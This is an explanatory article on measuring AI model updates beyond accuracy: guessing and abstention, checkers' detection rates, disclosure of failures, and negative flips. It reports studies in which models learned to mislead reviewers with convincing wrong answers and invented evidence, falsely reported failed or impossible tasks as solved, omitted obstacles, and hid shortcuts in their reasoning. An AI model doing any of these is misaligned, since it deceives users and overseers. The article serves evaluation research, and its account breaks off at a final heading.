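The accuracy of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini differed by only two points, but o4-mini, the older model, gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When the models answered, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini 46% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

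OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had already treated "not attempted" as a separate result. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger models, and those trained more to follow instructions, often gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. GPT-5-thinking-mini's results show that developers can reverse that trend even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

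### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience to measure both knowledge and guessing. Its "hallucination rate" uses only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined answers).

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, had a rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

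Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 46%, or about 40% of all the questions. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article, describes the 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible for a model that got more than half of the questions right.

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor show how much guessing can change while accuracy stays flat. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. But the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Starting from 88%, this gives roughly the following results per 100 questions:

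| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 23 | 22 |

The newer version gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no change.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list in September 2026, at 1%. A model could reach that rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, no matter how many there are. A model that got 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong would have a rate of 100%.

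The firm also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on it, with an accuracy of 67%. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, though it scored within a point of the top of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in the firm's overall intelligence index, a small step towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues want, but gives accuracy twice the weight.

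None of these figures measure whether a model declines the questions it would have gotten wrong. An evaluator could check by making the new version answer the questions it declined. If it gets 5% of them right, declining prevented many errors and withheld few correct answers. If it gets 60% right, the new version is keeping many useful answers from its users.

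## Whether people and automated checkers catch the errors

When a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, a checker may still reject it before anyone acts on it. An update can make a model's errors harder to catch without changing its benchmark accuracy, so more wrong answers would get past the checker.

### From errors to uncaught errors

The detection rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that a given checker rejects. The share it accepts is the false acceptance rate, so a checker that rejects 80% of the wrong answers has a false acceptance rate of 20%. As a share of all questions,

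uncaught errors = error rate × false acceptance rate.

Suppose the old and new versions each give 200 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and the same person checks both:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors | 40 | 80 |

The number of uncaught errors has doubled, although both versions are 80% accurate. Even a gain in accuracy might not make up for the fall in detection. If the new version made only 150 errors, 60 would get through, still more than the old version's 40. It would need to be 90% accurate to match the old version, assuming the uncaught errors are equally serious.

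Evaluators also need to measure how often a checker rejects right answers, because one that rejects every answer has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Suppose the checker in the example rejects 10% of right answers. It then accepts 720 right answers from each version, along with 40 wrong ones from the old version or 80 from the new one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 5.3% to 10%.

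A detection rate depends on both the model and the checker. An expert with an hour may catch an error that a hurried reader misses, and an automated checker may miss an error because it tends to make the same mistake. A claim that a new version's errors are harder to catch is incomplete without details of the checker, its instructions and the time it had.

### Designing a fair comparison

Researchers often plant errors in correct answers so that they know exactly where each error is. But planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that a test should use the model's own errors, because a checker can do well on random errors and still miss the kinds the model tends to make.

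An evaluator should also compare the two versions' detection rates on the same questions. Otherwise, a lower rate for the new version could mean only that its failures are on topics that are harder to check. Using only the 120 questions that both versions in the example got wrong avoids this problem, but it leaves out the new version's 80 new failures. Users are least prepared for those, so the evaluator should report the detection rate on them separately.

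If each answer is reviewed once, a fall in detection from 80% to 60% on 120 shared errors has a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 600 shared errors.

Human reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, and none of them should judge the same question twice, because they may remember it. They also need a fixed time limit close to what people would spend in practice. With unlimited time, they might catch nearly every error from both versions, which would hide a difference that matters to someone with three minutes. Including correct answers shows how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

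Running the same checker several times is a poor substitute for a better checker, because the errors that pass the first check are mostly ones that this checker tends to miss. Suppose it accepts 30% of wrong answers on one check. If repeated checks were independent, 0.24% of wrong answers would pass five in a row. In Han's mathematical model, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, about 4.9% would pass.

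### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether training can lower the detection rate while accuracy stays flat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Since people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the language model might learn to get higher ratings without being right more often.

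The study used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer.
- **Programming.** The model wrote programs to solve competition-style problems. The 10 reviewers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases of their own.

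The reviewers didn't know which version had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

For reading, the researchers trained the model with each of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments on this kind of task, and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare models' replies on that website. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

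Accuracy barely changed, but on questions that both versions got wrong, reviewers accepted many more of the wrong answers after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Each row had only about 100 shared errors, so each increase has a margin of error of around 13 points. With the task-specific reward, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

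The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. In one case, the trained model's program was worse than the earlier version's but more convincing. It passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier version's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. The trained model's programs also tended to be harder to read. Its arguments about the passages were self-contradictory less often, and it used invented evidence more convincingly.

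As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance increased much less than after training on approval.

### A dispute about how the models were trained

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of its training. They found that the training code cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

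The reward model scored answers from the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without any of the passage. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had. Almost the only way for the language model to earn a higher score was to make its argument more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected these faults for the reading task with the general reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. They had also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason step by step. When they kept those changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so that part of the original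 result must have depended on the older model or the prompt.

They did not repeat the human study, but their criticism concerns the training, so the reviewers' judgments still stand. People accepted far more wrong answers from one version than from another with about the same accuracy, which shows that detection can fall while accuracy stays flat. But the reading results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this, because developers would normally give both the model and the reward model the passages. The corrected rerun didn't cover the task-specific reward behind the 24.1-point increase, but that reward model wasn't given the passages either.

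The programming result is somewhat stronger, because its reward came from running the programs. But the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. Rewarding only the two easiest tests also encourages programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. Nobody has yet repeated the human study after correcting these problems.

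The total number of uncaught errors probably fell, because the error rate dropped from 51% to 28%. If reviewers had accepted 46.7% of the errors before training, they would have had to accept about 85% afterwards for the same number to get through. The remaining errors could still have been more convincing than before, so the rise to 72% doesn't show that they were easy to catch.

### Errors by stronger models

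Automated checkers let researchers compare many more models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had the same models check the answers. Each checker received a problem and a proposed solution, explained its judgment, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". To compare detection rates, the researchers used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once in 64 tries.

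Nearly every checker rejected a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. At those rates, it would accept fewer wrong answers from Qwen3 than from Llama only if Qwen3's error rate were less than about 39% of Llama's.

Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made basic mathematical mistakes, which are easy to spot. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

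This makes a weaker model with a checker more competitive than its accuracy suggests. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap among the remaining answers was 2.5 points.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues did not compare models with equal accuracy, so their results don't directly show what happens when an update leaves accuracy unchanged. The results are still a reason to check, because a new version could replace some arithmetic slips with the same number of subtle errors, which would leave its score unchanged but make its errors harder to catch.

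Wrong answer keys may exaggerate the trend, because a checker that accepts a right answer marked as wrong has made no mistake.

Using a stronger checker doesn't always help. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but on hard mathematics problems, checking scores levelled off at about 65%. This score is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted, so guessing would score 50%. Replacing a small Qwen checker with GPT-4o also made little difference when the answers came from strong models. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to current checkers.

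On harder problems, checkers rejected more right answers, but the rate at which they caught errors showed no clear trend. They often worked out their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more likely to be wrong when the problem was hard. A checker may therefore seem stricter when an update is tested on harder questions, even if it is only making more mistakes.

### Errors of omission

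Some kinds of error are harder to notice than others, whichever model makes them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture and a description of a situation, together with a model's judgment of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Each participant saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error:

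| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

If an update turned 100 contradictions into 100 omissions, reviewers with these detection rates would miss about 61 errors instead of 31. Participants who missed an error also trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

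The gap may be smaller in other settings. The researchers planted these errors, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figure for omissions, because a reader could notice that a step was missing without calling it "a factual or logical error". Moral judgments also often have no settled answer to check against, unlike most benchmark questions.

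Confident wording seemed to make people less critical. They reported an error in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", and in 50.4% when it used words such as "might". These figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was correct, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms.

Omissions were also the hardest errors for automated checkers. Six models caught between 30% and 68% of them, compared with 70 to 94% of contradictions. The instructions mattered a great deal:

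| Instructions to the checker | Omissions caught | Sound reasoning rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% |
| Look for each of the listed types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Look for omissions in particular | 90% | 50% |

Listing the types of error caught far more omissions without raising more false alarms. On a test with 800 right answers and 200 omissions, focusing on omissions alone would catch 22 more omissions than the list of types but reject 240 more right answers. That might be acceptable for medical advice, where omissions have made up most of the severe errors, but few people would accept it for everyday questions.

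### Whether the model says that it failed

A checker's work is much easier if the model reports its own failures. Researchers call this disclosure. It differs from abstention because the model has attempted the task, and from confidence because the model says outright that the attempt failed. The number of errors that get through is then

errors × (1 − disclosure rate) × false acceptance rate for undisclosed errors.

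With 200 errors and a checker that catches 80% of the undisclosed ones, a fall in disclosure from 50% to 25% would raise the number the checker misses from 20 to 30.

Models trained in the same way can vary widely in how often they disclose their failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. They started from a small Qwen model that already reported many of its failures and trained it 20 times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. The training rewarded solving the puzzle but not admitting failure.

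The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they disclosed between 26% and 90% of their failures. For a model that made 200 errors, that range would leave between about 19 and about 149 undisclosed. When the models didn't disclose a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of all failures.

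Even rounding differences could change the outcome. The researchers used the same random seed and data but split the calculations into batches of different sizes, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six runs, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%, while the solve rate ranged from 33% to 46%. Repeating a run with identical settings gave exactly the same model.

A change in disclosure between two releases may therefore be an accident of training that the developer did not notice. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This lowered the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 19 to 9 percentage points, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles.

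The main experiments used very small models, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, disclosure varied widely, but so did the solve rate. The results show that disclosure can be much less stable than accuracy, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

A disclosure may also fail to reach the person or program that needs it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid, and one changed detail made the other physically impossible. In one pair, one end of a beam had to lift off its support, but the impossible version included a gauge reading that showed that end moving down. The models had to finish each problem with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

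Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still reported the original as "solved". An engineer reading the full reply could see what had happened, but software that read only the status would accept the answer. Eight of the 12 cases involved the same type of beam problem, so such failures may be less common in other kinds of engineering.

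Models with similar solving ability differed greatly in how often they rejected impossible problems. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

A newer version also seemed much better than an older one, until the researchers tested both again:

| Test | Opus 4.8, valid solved | Opus 4.8, impossible rejected | Opus 5, valid solved | Opus 5, impossible rejected |
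|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 25 | 7 | 29 | 23 |
| Retest | 24 | 9 | 28 | 12 |
| Retest with a "flawed" status | 19 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Opus 5 had rejected 26 and 29 impossible problems in two other early runs, so its fall to 12 was unexpected. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model on its servers or Opus 5 varies that much between runs. A similar gap between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 held up, but on only 10 of the 21 pairs planned for that test.

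The last row of the table shows the effect of the answer format. When the models could report a problem as "flawed" and had to name the defect, both versions rejected every impossible problem, but Opus 4.8 also solved five fewer valid ones. A company that changes its answer format and its model at the same time could easily mistake the effect of one for the other.

Commercial updates can also change how often a model discloses problems while most other results stay about the same. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers don't want. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions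 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the disclosure rate depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

A model may report fewer problems without having had fewer. Google reported in October 2026 that accidentally penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning during training had led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Evaluators can avoid relying on the model's own account by creating the problem themselves. For instance, they can delete a file that a task requires and count how often each version's final report mentions that the file was missing.

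## Updating a model without losing what users rely on

An update that makes users' workarounds obsolete can do harm even if it reduces the number of errors. Suppose a firm sends all its tax questions to an accountant because its old model often gets them wrong. Of the model's 200 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, 150 are on tax, and the other 50 reach customers. The new version gives 150 wrong answers to the same questions, 60 on tax and 90 on other subjects. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but if the firm still sends only tax questions to the accountant, 90 errors reach customers instead of 50.

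### An adviser that improves from 80% to 85%

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how such an update affects people who take advice from an AI. Workers hired online played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An adviser called Marvin recommended an answer for each object and was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

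Accepting everything would also earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a simple rule (for example, it was wrong on every blue square), and workers saw the result of each decision.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group of workers got a compatible update, which left Marvin with a subset of its old errors, for example only the small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the workers' results. Workers with the incompatible update earned less than they would have with no update, because they had to learn Marvin's errors again.

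The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The gain over the remaining 75 objects would be 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one wrong recommendation. Results stabilized after workers adjusted, so the higher accuracy might have increased total earnings in a much longer game.

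The experiment is good evidence that people come to depend on an adviser's pattern of errors, but we can't infer much about language models from the size of the effect. The longer version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), found that people learn an error rule more easily when it involves few features and no randomness. A language model's errors can depend on small details of wording and vary between runs, and users may never find out that an answer was wrong. They probably have only a vague idea of when to trust the model, so an update has less to disrupt, but they would also take longer to notice that the errors had changed. Software built on a model doesn't adjust to the new errors until someone changes it.

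### Penalising new errors

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining preserves a model's correct answers. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans. On average, the second classifier kept between 40% and 76% of the first one's correct answers. The 40% came from a simple model of hospital deaths whose AUC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so accuracy may have fallen even though AUC rose. Accuracy must have fallen if the first model was right more than 62.5% of the time, since the second kept only 40% of its correct answers.

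To make updates more compatible, they added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

new loss = *L* + *λ* × *D*.

*L* is the usual loss, which grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. *D* equals *L* on examples that the old model got right and zero on all others. When *λ* is 2, a mistake on an example the old model got right counts three times as much as any other mistake.

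Raising *λ* a little made updates more compatible with almost no loss of accuracy, but raising it further began to reduce accuracy more. The reason is easier to see when the loss is written as (1 − *λ*) × *L* + *λ* × *D*, as Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) do in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. When *λ* is 1, the new model learns only from examples that the old one already got right, so the loss does not directly train it to correct the old model's errors.

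The same update can suit one user and disrupt another, so Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to examples from a single user's history. They report that this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, but the gains were very uneven. In one test with ten students, the median improvement was about 10%, three students did slightly worse, and one gained over 300%.

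### Copying the old model where it was right

The penalty did little to help larger neural networks. Yan and colleagues applied it when they retrained the same image classifier from a different random start. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it lowered the negative flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. The researchers explain that a penalty strong enough to have a real effect tends to make the network memorise its training images.

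Their alternative, positive-congruent training, uses the old model's full outputs as well as the list of examples it got right. It builds on distillation, which trains one model to imitate another:

new loss = *L* + *λ* × weight × distance between the two models' outputs.

The weight is *α* for every example, plus *β* if the old model got that example right. With *β* at zero, this is ordinary distillation, which gives the old model's mistakes and correct answers equal weight. With a positive *β*, it is focal distillation, which gives the correct answers more weight. The best version measured distance by the squared difference between the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

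| Training method, ImageNet | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Penalty on new errors | 29.34% | 5.72% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips, but since accuracy barely changed, it also removed most of the positive ones. The old model's error rate was 30.24%, which implies that the new model corrected errors on about 6.4% of all images without focal distillation, but only about 2.1% with it. Focal distillation mostly made the new model more like the old one. This suits people who want a replacement that behaves the same, but it leaves less reason to update.

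The last row of the table compares an old ensemble with a new one. An ensemble averages the outputs of many separately trained networks, so their chance differences partly cancel out. Two ensembles therefore agree more than two single networks do, and Yan and colleagues found that flips fell faster than errors as they added networks. But running an ensemble takes about as much computation as running all its networks, so they treat it as a target for methods that need less.

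For language tasks, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* set the goal of making the new model as accurate as possible while keeping its negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and a count of flips doesn't indicate which way to adjust it, so the paper replaced the limit with a distillation penalty. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) later proved that, under standard assumptions, training with such a limit converges at the usual rate to the best model that satisfies it as the amount of data grows. That model may still be less accurate than one trained without the limit.

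### Updates that add new categories

An update that teaches a classifier new categories is harder to keep compatible. Each new category competes with the old ones, so the old model's right answers end up with smaller margins over the alternatives. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, counter this in two ways:

- During training, they add a constant to the logits of all the new categories. This gives those categories a head start, so the model has to learn the old ones more firmly to get them right. In use, the head start is gone, and borderline images tend to go to an old category.
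- Too large a head start would leave the new categories poorly learned. To prevent this, they distil from two models at once. The old model guides the old categories, and a separately trained new model guides the new ones. The extra weight goes to answers that these models got right.

The negative flip rate on the old categories fell from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and from 9.15% to about 6% on ImageNet. The error rate over all categories hardly changed, except that one variant's was about one percentage point higher on ImageNet.

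In the same tests, focal distillation removed only 12 to 17% of the flips, far less than it did when Yan and colleagues retrained a model on the same categories. Tests that only retrain a model can therefore overstate how well a method would work on an update that adds something. Margin-preserving training also depends on a fixed list of categories, which a language model writing free text doesn't have.

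### Retraining adapters for language models

A company that uses an open language model often trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model, for its task. When the developer releases a new base model, the company has to train a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues measured how this affects individual answers and proposed a method, MUSCLE, to reduce the damage. They tested four updates: Llama 1 to 2, the chat model Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, and Microsoft's Phi 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2.

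MUSCLE works as follows:

1. Train an adapter for the old base model and another for the new one, on the same task data.
2. Copy the new adapter and continue training the copy on that data.
3. At each token of a training answer, check whether the copy's most likely token is the correct one.
4. If it is, pull the copy's probabilities towards those of the new model. If it isn't, pull them towards those of the old model.
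5. Use only the copy, called the compatibility adapter. The old model is no longer needed.

The loss is the average over all tokens of

*m* × KL(old, copy) + (1 − *m*) × KL(new, copy),

where *m* is 1 if the copy's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and KL is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities.

The table shows six of the 12 combinations of update and task in which each answer was either right or wrong. The HellaSwag task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Flip rates are shares of all items.

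| Task and update | Accuracy, old to new | Negative flip rate | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flip rate with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| PIQA, Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9% to 74.8% | 11.6% | 79.3% | 7.6% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 36.7% | 7.6% |
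| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% |

Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips where the gain in accuracy was smaller. Part of this pattern arises because the negative flip rate is a percentage of all items, including those the old model got wrong. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, so at most 3.4% could flip from right to wrong. But the 2.0% that did flip were 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved, a larger share than in any other GSM8K update.

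MUSCLE reduced negative flips in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest reduction, about 40%, was on HellaSwag for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The share of summaries that scored lower after the update fell by 16 to 27%.

About half of that 40% reduction corresponds to the rise in accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. The flip rate also fell from 52% to 41% of the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. The researchers suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models, but the copy also had more training than the ordinary new adapter. They compared several variants of the method on PIQA, but all of them used the old model, so the results don't show how much the extra training alone would have achieved.

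The method helped least when the old model was much weaker. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on GSM8K, accuracy fell by three points and flips barely decreased, because the adapter learned from a model that was nearly always wrong. MUSCLE also compares probabilities token by token, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not try it on updates that change how the model splits text into tokens, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

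### Whether a new version should repeat old mistakes

When the copy is wrong, MUSCLE pulls it towards the old model even if the old model was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have found ways to cope with a familiar mistake, so if the new version can't be right, it should make the same mistake as the old one. They propose a second flip rate that counts every item on which the new version is wrong and gives a different answer from the old one.

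The example with 1,000 questions had 80 negative flips and another 48 questions on which the versions gave different wrong answers, so the second rate is 12.8%. If the new version gave the same wrong answers as the old one on those 48, the second rate would fall to 8%, but accuracy and the ordinary negative flip rate would stay the same.

When a new version repeats an old mistake, this helps only people who know about the mistake. Someone who never noticed a wrong date gains nothing from seeing it again. A company that looks for errors by comparing the two versions' answers would also catch fewer of them. The rate also ignores severity. If the old version recommended a dangerous dose and the new version recommends a harmless but still incorrect dose, the change counts against the new version. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on the old model's biases, but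 they did not test for this.

The second rate is therefore most useful to a business that has built workarounds for particular errors. For most other users, a change from one wrong answer to another matters only if it makes the error more serious or harder to catch.

### Updates that are easier to attack

A new version can be as accurate as the old one on ordinary inputs and still fail when someone tries to fool it. Angioni and colleagues studied this with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. They call an image a robustness negative flip if none of the attacks they tried fooled the old model but at least one fooled the new model. They searched for attacks on each model separately, because an attack that fails on the old version may need only a small adjustment to work on the new one.

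In a comparison of seven published classifiers on 2,000 test images, attacks newly succeeded on about 2 to 6% of the images even when the new model was more robust on average. In one update, accuracy barely changed, from 86.9% to 87.1%, as did the share of images on which an attack worked, from 40.9% to 40.7%, yet attacks newly succeeded on 5.5% of the images.

Training to prevent ordinary flips can make a model much more vulnerable to attack. On the ten updates with the most robustness flips among those that improved both averages, positive-congruent training lowered the ordinary error rate by 4.6 points on average but raised the error rate under attack by 15.1 points. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%.

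Most of the damage probably came from continuing to train robust models on ordinary images, since a version of the method that used attacked images raised the error rate under attack by only 4.4 points. Angioni and colleagues' own method also trains on attacked images, but it copies the old model only where that model resisted the attack, and otherwise stays close to the new one. It left the error rate under attack almost unchanged and reduced ordinary flips by about one percentage point, but robustness flips by only 0.2 points.

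That work did not test language models, but the same check makes sense for them. An evaluator can start by rerunning prompts that failed to get past the old version's safeguards, but should also look for new prompts written to get past the new version's.

### Adding abstention without losing right answers

Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer may make it get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) treats this training as an update with a limit on negative flips, the same kind of constraint as in the earlier work on language tasks. The study used a small Qwen model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about images. Some test questions had no valid answer, and the right response to those was "none of the above".

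The method, ReFrain, leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. A simple formula, fitted to training questions, uses the model's scores for every possible first token to estimate whether the question is answerable.
2. On a separate set of questions, Zhang chooses the highest cut-off for this estimate that loses no more right answers than a set budget, such as 0.5% of the answerable questions.
3. If a new question falls below the cut-off, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer. All other answers stay as they were.

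ReFrain can therefore withhold a right answer but cannot change it to another option. The table shows the results on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions. CLIP-UP is an earlier method that trains the model on signals about how well the image and text match.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
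| ReFrain, budget of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to decline | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

With CLIP-UP, the model lost 62 right answers on the answerable questions, but accuracy on them fell by only 0.37 points because it also corrected 41 wrong ones. ReFrain's low losses are due in large part to the choice of cut-off. At the default cut-off, the same formula would have declined 92.2% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers.

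With ordinary training, the model declined far more of the unanswerable questions, so the better choice depends on how common those are. Based on these figures, ordinary training would give more correct responses overall than ReFrain with the 0.5% budget if more than about 12% of questions were unanswerable. Someone who relies on particular answers might still prefer ReFrain.

On a new set of images, ReFrain lost no right answers on the 912 answerable questions. Ordinary training also did well there, losing four right answers but correcting five errors and declining more unanswerable questions. Setting the budget for lost answers to zero doesn't guarantee that none will be lost on new questions. With two other base models, ReFrain lost two and four right answers, despite losing none on the questions used to set the cut-off.

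### Predicting negative flips during use

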